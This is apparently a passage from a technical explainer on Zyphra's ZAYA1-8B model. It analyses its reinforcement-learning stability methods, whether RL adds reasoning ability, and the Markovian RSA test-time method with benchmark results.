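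Zyphra did not publish scores after each stage or train versions of the model with a stage left out, so we can't tell how much each stage contributed. The programming gain very likely came from the first three stages, because the model scored 65.0 on LiveCodeBench-v6 just before behavioral RL, almost the same as its final 64.8. We don't know whether that gain came from the puzzles, the contest problems or the three code tasks.

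### Whether the model learned anything new

Washbourne and colleagues think that pretraining and midtraining gave the model most of its reasoning ability, and that RL mainly made it use that ability more reliably. They base this on pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If a model already solves a problem once in 64 attempts, RL may only need to make that solution more common.

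The checkpoint after reasoning midtraining had a lot of unused ability by this measure. Anthony and colleagues reported that it averaged 32.0% on HMMT but solved 79.2% of the problems at least once in 64 attempts. Their similar result on GPQA-Diamond, 53.4% on average and 91.2% for the best of 16, is much weaker evidence because the questions have four options. Random guessing would find the right one at least once in 16 attempts 99% of the time.

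Making existing solutions more common may not fully explain the gains on AIME 2025. The midtraining checkpoint's best-of-64 score was 84.5%, while the pre-behavioral checkpoint averaged 88.3% on single attempts. Making existing solutions more common cannot raise the average above the share of problems the model could already solve. However, 64 attempts may miss rare solutions, so the midtraining checkpoint may have been able to solve more problems than its score shows. The later checkpoint could also write longer traces and had gone through SFT, so any extra ability need not have come from RL.

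Other research partly supports Zyphra's view. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) concluded that base models could already produce the solutions their RL-trained versions gave. They also found that models could often solve a narrower range of problems as RL progressed. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a small mathematics model answered 29 school-level problems correctly only after RL, but the original model had solved each of them within 64 attempts. Longer training did modestly improve reasoning.

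Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied which word choices accounted for the improvement from RL. RL had raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They had the base model write the solutions but substituted the RL model's top token wherever the two models' top choices differed, which was about 4% of the time. This recovered 90.5% of the gain. Only making the base model begin with "Alright", as the RL model does, recovered 35% of the gain. Forcing it to write "Wait" at set points cut its score to 4.5%, so the gain came from choosing the right words at the right moments.

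With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solved 61.6% of problems and the RL model solved 61.4%. Zhang, Lu and colleagues caution that this doesn't settle whether RL creates new reasoning. With so many attempts, a model can also get problems right by luck. AIME has only 1,000 possible answers, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time.

The best evidence that RL can add new ability comes from experiments by Zhang, Neubig and Yue, who controlled all of their models' training data. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on arithmetic problems of 2 to 10 operations, then applied RL at different levels of difficulty. On problems of 2 to 10 operations, RL raised the average score but not pass@128. RL on problems of 11 to 14 operations, just beyond what the models could do reliably, raised pass@128 by as much as 42 points and also improved performance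 on problems of 15 to 20 operations. Training on problems that were far too hard did not have this effect.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) offers similar evidence from larger models. Its method finds problems at the edge of a model's ability, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then applies RL. This raised both single-attempt scores and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. The guidance may account for much of the gain, since it shows the model approaches it might not have found alone.

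Zyphra trained the model under conditions similar to those in which RL added ability. It kept puzzles near the edge of what the model could do and removed problems that had become easy. Some of the prompts that asked the model to combine solutions contained reasoning from stronger models, which could have introduced new approaches. MaxRL may have helped too. In the Qwen3 experiments by Tajwar and colleagues, MaxRL raised pass@*k* above that of both the base model and the GRPO version in seven of eight tests, while GRPO often lowered pass@*k* at high *k*.

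This fits Washbourne and colleagues' observation that pass@*k* stayed level or rose during RL wherever it was not already near its maximum. A rise would suggest that RL did more than bring out existing ability, but they give no figures. Comparing pass@*k* for the SFT and pre-behavioral checkpoints at the same length limit would show how much ability RL added.

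## How reinforcement learning was kept stable

Each RL update assumes that the current model generated the answers it is learning from, which was never quite true in Zyphra's system. Some tokens came from an older version of the model. Zyphra also used separate programs to generate answers and to train on them, and the two computed slightly different probabilities from the same weights. These mismatches can build up until training collapses, so Zyphra put a lot of work into reducing them and limiting their effects.

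### Writing and training at the same time

The simplest way to run RL is to alternate between using all the GPUs to generate rollouts and using all of them to train. Rollouts vary in length, so many GPUs are underused while the longest rollouts finish. Generating enough rollouts for several updates at once keeps the GPUs busier, but by the last of those updates the rollouts come from an outdated version of the model.

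Zyphra used PipelineRL, which splits the GPUs into two groups. One group writes rollouts continuously, and the other trains on them as they finish. When new weights arrive, the first group pauses briefly to load them, then continues its unfinished rollouts. Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025) tested the method in *PipelineRL* by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 17,000 mathematics problems, using 128 Nvidia H100s. PipelineRL reached the same reward about twice as fast as a method that alternated between writing rollouts and training, with 32 updates per round of rollouts. With 64 updates per round, the alternating method became unstable.

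With PipelineRL, a single rollout can contain tokens from several versions of the model, with the oldest at the start. Part of the KV cache also comes from older weights. Piché and colleagues found that recomputing the cache after each update brought the output only slightly closer to the newest model's, so they kept the old cache.

Zyphra used two to five times as many workers to generate responses as to train the model, and sent the generating workers new weights every two updates. Washbourne and colleagues say that the model generating responses was at most two updates behind the one being trained. It isn't clear whether this limit covers the first tokens of a very long response. Responses in the puzzle stage were around 50,000 tokens long, and if training made more than two updates while one was being generated, its first tokens would come from weights more than two updates old.

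Two updates is still a cautious limit. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found that PipelineRL worked equally well with limits of four and eight. *Motif 3* (2026) used a stricter limit, discarding rollouts more than one update old.

### Limiting how far a token's probability can move

RL methods usually correct for old rollouts by weighting each token by its probability under the current version of the model divided by its probability under the version that generated it. This correction becomes unreliable when the two versions differ too much, so most methods define a trust region, a limit beyond which a token no longer contributes to the update.

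PPO, the standard method (GRPO is a variant of it), sets this limit on the ratio itself, typically at about 0.8 to 1.2. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this is the wrong quantity for a model with a huge vocabulary. Zyphra adopted their alternative, which limits the absolute change in the token's probability to a threshold δ:

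|current probability − probability when written| ≤ δ

Zyphra set δ to 0.1. Two of the examples that Qi and colleagues give show how the rules differ:

| Change in probability | Ratio | Absolute change | PPO's rule | Zyphra's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 to 0.001 | 100 | 0.00099 | Blocks | Allows |
| 0.99 to 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.19 | Allows | Blocks |

The first change hardly affects what the model writes, while the second cuts the probability of a token the model was nearly certain of by almost a fifth. In the original method, the rule blocks a token only if the update would push its probability further from the old value. Washbourne and colleagues mention the threshold but not this condition.

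Qi and colleagues tested stability by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve some of the time, so a stable method should eventually teach it to solve them all. Training collapsed with methods that had no trust region, while the new rule brought the model close to a perfect score. Most of the damage came from tokens in wrong answers whose probability had fallen by more than 0.5. These made up at most 0.5% of updates, but blocking only them prevented collapse.

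The trust region worked only when the change was measured from the probability that the writing program had recorded. Training collapsed when the training program recomputed the old probability instead. This makes sense, because a recomputed probability hides any disagreement between the two programs.

The rule checks only the token the model wrote, so it can miss shifts in probability among the alternatives. Qi and colleagues also tried tracking the 20 most likely tokens at each position, but this worked about as well.

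### When the two programs choose different experts

Zyphra generated rollouts with vLLM, an open-source program for running language models quickly, and computed the updates with separate training software. Computers round the result of each addition, so two programs that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different totals. This usually changes a dense model's output only slightly, but in a mixture of experts it can send a token to a different expert if the router's top two choices are nearly tied. The training software then computes the update based on an expert that the model did not use when it wrote the token.

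Routers often choose different experts when the same text is run through a different program. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which Qwen3-30B-A3B answered 2,048 mathematics problems in one program, and the same text was then run through another. About 10% of the routers' choices differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer.

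Zyphra has not published the corresponding figures for ZAYA1-8B. Near-ties that could change which expert is chosen should be rarer in its layers, because the router picks one expert out of 16, while Qwen3-30B-A3B picks eight out of 128. But switching an expert in ZAYA1-8B replaces the layer's whole expert output instead of a fraction of it.

The remedy is router replay. While generating a response, vLLM records which expert each token used in each of the 40 layers. The training software then sends each token to the same experts. In the version Ma and colleagues describe, the training software still computes the router's probabilities itself, so the router can keep learning. The record is small, with about 704,000 expert IDs for a response of 17,600 tokens.

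Ma and colleagues measured the effect with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. Replay halved the divergence between the two programs, from 0.0015 to 0.00075, close to the 0.00064 of a dense Qwen model. In one RL experiment, training without replay collapsed after 60 steps, with a best average of 62.2% on four mathematics benchmarks. With replay, it ran for all 180 steps and reached 71.8%. Replay slowed training by only about 3%. Freezing the router's weights did not prevent collapse.

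Replay also helps with rollouts generated by an earlier version of the model. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) explains that updating the model can change which expert a token goes to, and that replay keeps the original choice.

PipelineRL makes it harder to reproduce a rollout's expert choices in training, because the weights can change in the middle of the rollout. If the KV cache is then recomputed, the text generated before the change has two sets of expert choices, one from when the model generated it and one from the recomputation. A single training pass cannot reproduce both. Ma and colleagues note that keeping the old cache avoids the conflict, but the rest of the rollout is then generated from outdated keys and values. PipelineRL keeps the cache by default, but Washbourne and colleagues do not say whether Zyphra did.

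Zyphra calls replay the most important change for keeping RL stable in a mixture of experts, and reports that it stabilized training at high learning rates that had been unstable before. Zyphra does not publish training curves with and without replay. Results from Qi and colleagues suggest that replay may be less essential when the trust region is well designed. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, their rule without replay beat older methods that used it. Adding replay improved their results further, which supports Zyphra's decision to use both.

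### Operations kept in 32-bit precision

Zyphra stored weights and did most calculations in BF16, a 16-bit number format that covers a wide range of sizes but keeps only two or three significant digits. The next number after 1 in BF16 is about 1.008, so adding 0.003 to 1 rounds back to 1. FP32, the standard 32-bit format, keeps about seven digits.

Both programs used FP32 for the same short list of operations, which Zyphra extended as it found the causes of disagreements:

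- the final multiplication that scores the next token, and the calculation of the loss;
- CCA's stored state, the query-key mean, and the normalization steps;
- the router's softmax and the additions to the residual stream.

Without these changes, the disagreement between the programs caused sudden jumps in the size of the gradients.

*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) proposes the simpler solution of using FP16 throughout. This 16-bit format keeps more digits than BF16 but covers a narrower range, so small gradients can round to zero. Multiplying the loss by a large number before computing the gradients, then dividing the gradients by the same number, prevents most of this. Zyphra tried FP16 but found that BF16 with the FP32 list gave enough agreement between training and inference and kept the wider range.

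With the FP32 list and router replay, the KL divergence between the two programs was 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, and the correlation between their token probabilities was above 0.9996. A divergence this small is about half the average squared difference in log probability, so a token's probability typically differed by about 1.6% between the programs. For example, a token with a probability of 0.500 in one program might have 0.508 in the other.

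The agreement is close, but Washbourne and colleagues measured it on 4,000-token responses, much shorter than most in training, so the measurement does not show whether the programs agree as closely 50,000 tokens into a rollout.

### How a KL penalty came to reward longer answers

Many RL recipes subtract a penalty from the reward when the model moves away from an earlier version of itself. When Zyphra tested a strong penalty of this kind with PipelineRL, responses kept getting longer without a matching rise in reward. Washbourne and colleagues explain this by showing that the penalty had the wrong sign.

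The penalty uses a log-ratio for each token:

*k*ₜ = log(current probability) − log(probability when written)

Suppose the model has two possible next tokens, A and B. The old version gave them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the current version gives them 0.7 and 0.3. The log-ratio is then +0.154 for A and −0.288 for B. Its average depends on which version wrote the text:

- current version: 0.7 × 0.154 − 0.3 × 0.288 ≈ +0.02
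- old version: 0.6 × 0.154 − 0.4 × 0.288 ≈ −0.02

When the current version generates the text, the average is a KL divergence, which is never negative, so subtracting it from the reward acts as a penalty. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that applying the penalty this way gives an unbiased gradient in this case. When an older version generates the text, the average is minus a KL divergence, so subtracting it from the reward acts as a bonus instead.

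The bonus then grows with length, because the method adds up the log-ratios over the whole response:

adjusted reward = reward − β × (*k*₁ + *k*₂ + … )

The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose β is 0.01 and the log-ratios average −0.0005 per token. A correct answer of 10,000 tokens gets a bonus of 0.05, and one of 40,000 tokens gets 0.20. Their adjusted rewards are 1.05 and 1.20, so training favours the longer correct answer.

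PipelineRL can make this worse. The opening of a long rollout is usually its oldest part, so it contributes most of the bonus. Because the adjusted reward applies to every token in the rollout, the opening also affects how strongly training reinforces the newer tokens at the end.

The sign error follows from the mathematics. It is less certain that this error caused all of the growth in length, and Washbourne and colleagues call that their working explanation. They suggest adding up the log-ratios separately for each part of a rollout that came from a single version of the model, and scaling each sum by that version's age. This would keep the old opening from affecting later tokens, but the log-ratio would still have the wrong sign for old text.

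Zyphra removed the penalty and relied on the trust region instead of trying either remedy. Removing the penalty probably did little harm, because it compared the model only with the recent version that generated the rollout and so did not directly limit how far the model could drift over the whole of RL.

Zyphra also avoided a length bias in standard GRPO, which averages the loss over the tokens in each response. Under that method, a wrong answer of 40,000 tokens is penalized only a quarter as much per token as one of 10,000, so training discourages long wrong answers less. Zyphra instead summed the token losses within each response, then averaged across responses.

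### An optimizer without momentum

Zyphra kept Muon for RL but removed its momentum, the running average of past gradients. Muon normally computes this as

*m*ₜ = μ *m*ₜ₋₁ + *g*ₜ

where *g*ₜ is the current gradient. With μ at 0.95, a common setting, a gradient from ten updates ago still counts for 60% of its original weight. Zyphra set μ to 0, so each update depends only on the current batch.

Washbourne and colleagues argue that momentum suits pretraining because successive batches are similar. In RL, the problems, the rollouts and the version of the model that generated them can all change from batch to batch, so old gradients may point in the wrong direction. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on another language model, describes resetting the optimizer for a similar reason whenever the GPUs generating rollouts received new weights. Zyphra sent new weights every two updates, so such a reset would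 let momentum carry over only from the first update to the second, and removing momentum completely is a small further step.

It also saves memory. At 4 bytes per number, the running average for the 8.3 billion parameters in the layers would take about 33 GB across the training GPUs.

Zyphra did not run an ablation comparing Muon with and without momentum, and Washbourne and colleagues present the choice as something that worked, not as a general recommendation. Other research gives only indirect evidence:

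- *Resetting the Optimizer in Deep RL* (2023) found that regularly clearing Adam's running averages improved an agent's performance across 55 Atari games. This supports the general idea, but for a different optimizer and a very different task.
- *One-Step Gradient Delay is Not a Barrier* (2026) found that in pretraining, using gradients one step old raised the loss of a small model by only 0.012 with Muon at a momentum of 0.95. Old gradients are therefore not always a reason to drop momentum, though pretraining lacks the changing rollouts that worried Zyphra.
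- *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* (2026) reports that its full method, which includes Muon, kept improving while several versions with Adam got worse. *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that the benefit depends on the learning rate, and that a well-tuned AdamW nearly matched Muon in one comparison. Both bear more on the choice of Muon than on the removal of momentum.

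### Catching repetition

Zyphra's compression test keeps training from reinforcing repetition in rollouts that still reach the right answer. It converts the tokens to their ID numbers and compresses each chunk with LZ77, a standard method that replaces repeated passages with short references to earlier copies. If each ID takes 4 bytes, a 500-token chunk is 2,000 bytes, so compressing it to under 100 bytes would cross the 5% threshold and cancel the reward. The compressor retains recent text from one chunk to the next, so it can also detect a passage that repeats across a chunk boundary.

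The test can look back only 1,024 bytes, however, or 256 tokens at 4 bytes each. It should catch a model stuck on one sentence, but it could miss one that keeps repeating a 500-token paragraph, because the previous copy would be too far back. The 5% threshold is also deliberately conservative, so responses with milder repetition keep their reward.

### Stray tokens that training can reinforce

Washbourne and colleagues also found brief bursts of gibberish in otherwise sensible reasoning. While counting brackets in a puzzle, for example, the model might produce an unused vocabulary entry or an unrelated foreign character, then continue almost normally.

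They traced these tokens to random sampling. At the affected positions, the model's three most likely tokens were usually sensible and had a median combined probability of 0.7. The remaining probability was spread over the rest of the vocabulary. Each strange token was extremely unlikely, but there were so many that the software sometimes picked one. If such tokens had a combined probability of just 1 in 10,000 at every position, a response of 17,600 tokens would contain one or two on average.

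If an answer is correct, training raises the probability of every token in it, including any stray ones. MaxRL makes this push especially strong when correct answers are rare. Zyphra's trust region does little to prevent it, because a token can go from one in ten million to one in a thousand without coming near the 0.1 limit. PPO's rule would block such a large relative increase. Zyphra's limit therefore lets training reinforce useless rare tokens as well as useful ones.

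Zyphra monitored the problem by tracking how many tokens in each rollout had IDs near the top of the vocabulary's range, where many rare tokens are. A rise often came before other signs of trouble. To find individual stray tokens, the team looked for tokens with a high ID and a probability below about one in two million, but considered this test too imprecise for cancelling rewards.

Min-p sampling addresses the cause by removing every token whose probability is less than a set fraction of the most likely token's, then picking from the rest. With the fraction at 10⁻⁵ and a top token probability of 0.4, it excludes any token with a probability below 1 in 250,000. On the worst test checkpoint, min-p sampling reduced the share of flagged responses from 19.9% to 0.1%.

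Much of that drop follows from how the test works. Whenever the top token has a probability above about 5%, min-p removes every token unlikely enough for the test to flag. The result shows that min-p stops the software from picking these tokens, but not that it improves the model's reasoning.

Using min-p during RL would create another mismatch, because removing some tokens raises the probabilities of those that remain. The training software would need a list of the tokens the writing program had removed to compute the same probabilities. Washbourne and colleagues recommend recording and replaying that list, much as router replay does for experts, but they do not say that they did so when training ZAYA1-8B.

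## Markovian RSA, which combines many attempts at a problem

Markovian RSA is the test-time method Zyphra used to get ZAYA1-8B's headline score of 89.6 on HMMT 2025. Zyphra built it from two ideas that other researchers published in the autumn of 2025. In one, a model combines its own attempts over several rounds, and in the other, it continues reasoning from only the end of what it has already written.

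### Recursive Self-Aggregation

A majority vote over many attempts uses only their final answers, so it discards any correct steps in attempts that end in a wrong answer. *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method, RSA, that can reuse those steps.

RSA begins with a population of independent attempts. To produce each new attempt, the software picks a few members of the population at random, puts them in a prompt with the problem, and asks the model for an improved solution. When there are as many new attempts as old ones, they replace the old population and the process repeats. No verifier checks the answers along the way. At the end, the software returns a random member of the last population.

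Venkatraman and colleagues ran most of their tests on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, with a population of 16, four attempts in each prompt, and ten rounds:

| Method | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | LiveCodeBench-v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 43.9 | 27.2 | 49.6 |
| Refining one solution ten times | 53.3 | 39.2 | 51.4 |
| Majority vote | 68.3 | 35.0 | – |
| One round of combining | 56.5 | 36.2 | 51.9 |
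| RSA, ten rounds | 73.2 | 47.6 | 56.7 |

The majority vote and RSA each had a budget of 160 attempts, though RSA's prompts also contained four earlier solutions. RSA beat the vote by about 5 points on AIME and more than 12 on HMMT. On SuperGPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level knowledge, the vote scored slightly higher, 48.2% to 47.4%.

RSA seems to work mainly by spreading correct solutions that the population already contains. Venkatraman and colleagues tracked how often at least one member of the population was correct. On the two mathematics contests, this rate stayed roughly level from round to round, while average accuracy rose toward it. If none of the first 16 attempts solves a problem, further rounds will seldom help. A larger population is more likely to contain a correct solution, but correct solutions then need more rounds to spread.

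### The Markovian Thinker

RSA puts whole solutions into its prompts, which becomes expensive when a model writes tens of thousands of tokens per solution. Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, showed that a model can often continue from a short excerpt instead. ("Markovian" is a mathematical term for a process whose next step depends only on its current state, not on how it got there.)

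In their method, Delethink, the model reasons in chunks of 8K tokens. At the end of a chunk, the software deletes everything except the question and the last 4K tokens, and the model continues from there. (In practice they also kept the first 100 tokens of the first chunk, which may contain a plan.) The first chunk adds 8K tokens of reasoning and each later one adds 4K, so five chunks give

8K + 4 × 4K = 24K tokens

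of reasoning, although the model never has much more than 8K tokens in front of it. The total computation grows in proportion to the length of the reasoning, whereas ordinary attention makes it grow with the square. Aghajohari and colleagues estimated that RL with traces averaging 96K tokens would take 7 months of one H100's time with Delethink and 27 months without it.

On AIME and HMMT, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with RL to reason this way matched or beat the same model trained with ordinary 24K-token traces. It also kept improving when allowed to reason for up to 128K tokens, while the ordinary version levelled off at about the length it had trained on.

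Larger models could work from excerpts without such training. With 16K chunks, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking recovered most or all of their usual accuracy. Crosswords were harder, because a model needs every word it has filled in, and the excerpt may not include them all. The approach suits mathematics better, since a model can often restate the few results it still needs.

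### One problem worked through

Markovian RSA combines attempts as RSA does, but passes on only the tail of each one. It has five settings: the number of traces per round (*N*), the number of tails in each prompt (*C*), the number of combining rounds (*T*), the token budget for each trace (β) and the length of the tail (τ). For the headline score, Washbourne and colleagues used *N* = 16, *C* = 4, *T* = 2, β = 40K and τ = 4K. The steps are then:

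1. The model makes 16 independent attempts at the problem, each with up to 40K tokens of reasoning. The software keeps the last 4K tokens of each trace.
2. The software builds 16 prompts, each with the problem and four tails drawn at random. The model writes a new trace of up to 40K tokens for each prompt, and the software again keeps the last 4K.
3. The software builds 16 more prompts from the new tails. The model's answers to these prompts are the result.

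This makes 48 traces in all. Each tail appears in four prompts on average and has only a 1% chance of appearing in none.

Suppose that 4 of the first 16 attempts reach the right answer. On average, 27% of the prompts in the next round will contain no correct tail, 48% will contain one, and 24% will contain two or more. If the model answers correctly 10% of the time with no correct tail, 60% with one, and 90% with two or more, about 9 of the 16 new traces will be correct. With 9 correct tails to draw from, 2% of the prompts in the last round will contain none and 81% will contain two or more. About 13 of the 16 final answers will then be correct, up from 4.

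A problem's score is the proportion of its final answers that are correct, so this problem would score about 81%. The method can also make things worse by spreading a wrong answer if most of the tails agree on it.

Each prompt carries at most 4 × 4K = 16K tokens of earlier reasoning. Passing on whole traces could take 4 × 40K = 160K tokens, which exceeds the model's maximum length of 131K. This is a tenfold reduction in the worst case, but the typical reduction is closer to fourfold. The headline runs generated about 740K tokens per problem, or about 15K per trace if spread over 48 traces, so four whole traces would take about 60K tokens.

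### Related methods as special cases

Three changes to the settings turn Markovian RSA into simpler methods:

| Setting | Resulting method |
|---|---|
| *T* = 0 | Plain sampling: 16 independent attempts, never combined |
| τ = β | RSA, which passes on whole traces |
| *C* = 1 | Chunked reasoning as in the Markovian Thinker, with 16 traces running side by side |

*PaCoRe* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method that none of these settings reproduces. It also runs many traces in parallel over several rounds, but it passes on only the conclusion that the model writes after its reasoning, which is usually shorter than a 4K tail. Markovian RSA can use the end of an unfinished trace, but PaCoRe needs a token budget large enough for most traces to finish, because a trace that runs out of tokens has no conclusion to pass on.

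Hu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model for PaCoRe, starting from one that scored 75.4 on HMMT 2025 in single attempts. With PaCoRe, the trained model scored 92.9 using 869K tokens per problem and 94.5 using 1.8 million. They give GPT-5 a score of 93.2 on the same contest, whereas Zyphra uses 88.3. The 92.9 is about 3 points higher than Zyphra's 89.6, which took a similar number of tokens. But the PaCoRe model is dense, so each token takes six to ten times as much computation as in ZAYA1-8B, depending on whether ZAYA1-8B's output step is included.

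They also tried passing whole traces from one round to the next, and accuracy fell as they added more computation. This supports passing on less text, but they had trained the model on conclusions rather than whole traces, which may also explain the drop.

Washbourne and colleagues used LiveCodeBench-v6 to test a hybrid that passes on a trace's finished answer if it has one, and its unfinished reasoning otherwise. The pre-behavioral checkpoint scored 65.0 in single attempts, 69.2 with Markovian RSA and 71.1 with the hybrid. They had trained the model on both kinds of prompt, so they do not attribute the difference to training alone. The hybrid probably does better because the answer to a programming problem is a complete program, which the model can read and correct in the next round, while the last 4K tokens of reasoning may contain only parts of one.

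This result weakens one of Zyphra's arguments for tails. Washbourne and colleagues say that tails work in areas such as code, where passing on only final answers is not directly applicable. But on code, passing on finished answers did better than passing on tails when finished answers existed.

### Training the model to combine solutions

Ordinary training data pairs one problem with one solution, so a model rarely sees a prompt with several competing solutions. Zyphra made such examples for SFT from datasets that often contain eight solutions to each problem, all written by a stronger model. Zyphra picked some of these, typically four, and put their tails in a prompt. The stronger model wrote a new solution from that prompt, and ZAYA1-8B learned to imitate it. There are 70 ways to pick four solutions out of eight, so one problem can supply many examples.

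Zyphra did not check these new solutions with a verifier. This let it include problems whose answers are hard to check, but some examples may have taught the model to settle on a wrong answer.

In RL, the tails came either from stronger models or from earlier versions of ZAYA1-8B. The model wrote one solution to each prompt, and a verifier graded it as it would for any other problem. Prompts that asked the model to combine mathematics solutions made up 12.5% of the first phase of the mathematics and code stage and 19.4% of the second. Zyphra also used code prompts of this kind but grouped them with its other code tasks.

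All of these RL prompts matched the first round of combining, when the tails come from independent attempts. In later rounds, the tails come from traces that already combine earlier attempts, so they are likely to be more alike. Zyphra left training on later rounds to future work.

There is good evidence that training a model to combine solutions helps. Venkatraman and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 with ordinary RL and found that, when both used RSA, the trained model did worse than the original on four of five benchmarks. When they added prompts containing four candidate solutions to the RL training, the model beat the ordinary RL version on all five benchmarks and the original on four. It improved substantially at programming, although the training problems contained no code.

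Hu and colleagues found that their model initially gained little from extra computation on programming problems. It tended to ignore the earlier solutions in the prompt and start again. As RL continued, it referred to them more often and its scores rose.

Zyphra compared ZAYA1-8B with Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, which Alibaba did not train for Markovian RSA. Both models ran the method with two combining rounds, a 16K-token budget, 4K-token tails and up to 40K tokens for the final response. Washbourne and colleagues report that the Qwen model gained substantially less and conclude that training for the method was important.

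The comparison cannot isolate the effect of that training, because the two models also differ in architecture, training data and the rest of their post-training. The 16K budget may also favor one model. If the Qwen model needs more tokens to reach an answer, more of its tails would come from unfinished attempts. A better test would compare ZAYA1-8B with a version trained without the combining prompts.

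### Scores at each setting

Washbourne and colleagues published results for five settings, all with 16 traces per round. The single-attempt scores in the first row are for the same pre-behavioral checkpoint.

| Method | *T* | *C* | Budget (β) | Tail (τ) | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | – | – | – | – | 88.3 | 82.7 |
| Chunked reasoning | 4 | 1 | 8K | 4K | 82.1 | 75.0 |
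| Markovian RSA | 2 | 4 | 8K | 4K | 86.5 | 80.8 |
| Markovian RSA | 2 | 4 | 16K | 4K | 88.8 | 87.1 |
| Markovian RSA | 2 | 4 | 40K | 4K | 91.9 | 89.6 |
| Markovian RSA | 2 | 4 | 40K | 8K | 90.8 | 89.2 |

The token budget for each trace matters most. At 8K, the method scored about 2 points lower than a single attempt on both contests, despite using many more traces. The budget was probably too small for the earlier traces. The median response in the first stage of RL was about 17,600 tokens, so many 8K traces must have stopped before reaching an answer, and the tails passed to the model would contain unfinished or mistaken work. A lack of room for the final response is unlikely to be the cause, because it had a separate limit of 40K tokens in every Markovian RSA run.

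At 16K, the method gained 4.4 points over a single attempt on HMMT but only 0.5 on AIME. At 40K, it gained 6.9 points on HMMT and 3.6 on AIME. Each contest has 30 problems, so the gains at 40K amount to about two more problems solved on HMMT and about one more on AIME.

Doubling the tail from 4K to 8K lowered the scores by 1.1 and 0.4 points, which is too little to show that longer tails are harmful. Washbourne and colleagues conclude only that the 4K tail was not limiting the method's scores on these two contests.

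They also use the table to measure the benefit of combining different traces. With an 8K budget, Markovian RSA beat chunked reasoning, in which each trace continues only from its own tail, by 4.4 points on AIME and 5.8 on HMMT. But chunked reasoning had four rounds after the first, while Markovian RSA had two, and they state the 40K limit for the final response only for Markovian RSA. If the chunked traces stopped at 8K tokens in every round, each had at most 40K tokens of reasoning in total, while Markovian RSA could use 40K in its final response alone. Some of the gap may therefore come from the longer final response.

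### Tokens, computation and time

The 16K setting generated about 440K tokens per problem, and the 40K setting about 740K. If a single attempt at these contests is about as long as the median response early in RL, those totals equal about 25 and 42 single attempts. Zyphra recommends the 16K setting for ordinary use and reserves the 40K setting for measuring the model's maximum performance.

The totals count only the tokens that the model wrote. In the two combining rounds, it also read 32 prompts, each with up to 16K tokens of tails, for a total of up to 512K tokens. Reading is much faster than writing because the model can process a whole prompt at once, but the layers do about as much arithmetic per token in both cases.

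Washbourne and colleagues argue that the fair measure of cost is active parameters multiplied by tokens. DeepSeek-V3.2 has 37 billion active parameters. By this measure, 740K tokens from ZAYA1-8B cost as much as

740K × 0.76 / 37 ≈ 15K tokens

from DeepSeek-V3.2, or 26K if ZAYA1-8B's output step is included. Hu and colleagues found that an earlier DeepSeek model, V3.1-Terminus, used about 20K tokens per problem on HMMT 2025. With Markovian RSA at its highest reported setting for this contest, ZAYA1-8B therefore needs roughly as much computation per problem as a single attempt by a far larger model. Its main advantage is in memory, because DeepSeek-V3.2 has 671 billion parameters to store.

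The method can still be fast, since a GPU can generate 16 traces together much more efficiently than one after another. Washbourne and colleagues found that a light version, with 8 traces per round and an 8K budget, took about 0.4 times as long as a single long attempt on their system, but they do not give its accuracy. The version with 16 traces and the same budget was less accurate than a single attempt, so the light version probably is too.

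### Harder problems on APEX-shortlist

Washbourne and colleagues also tested the method on APEX-shortlist, a harder mathematics benchmark. In single attempts, the finished ZAYA1-8B scored 32.2, compared with 21.4 for Qwen3.5-4B, 17.1 for Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 and 6.1 for Google's Gemma-4-E4B. They ran Markovian RSA at three levels of effort, always with four 4K tails in each prompt:

| Level | Combining rounds | Traces per round | Budget | Score |
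|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 2 | 16 | 8K | 33.3 |
| High | 8 | 16 | 16K | 46.1 |
| Extra high | 8 | 32 | 32K | 51.8 |

The light setting scored only 1.1 points higher than a single attempt, and the comparison mixes two versions of the model because Zyphra ran Markovian RSA on the pre-behavioral checkpoint. The higher settings raised the score by much more. The results don't show which change helped most, because these settings changed the number of rounds and the budget together, and the highest one also doubled the number of traces. But the results suggest that the model can keep combining solutions usefully for several rounds beyond the one round it was trained on.

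The extra-high setting used about 5.5 million tokens per problem, across up to 288 traces. At this setting, ZAYA1-8B outscored both DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-OSS-120B at high reasoning effort. Zyphra took those models' scores from the leaderboard of MathArena, which tests models on mathematics contests, and notes that MathArena may have tested them differently.

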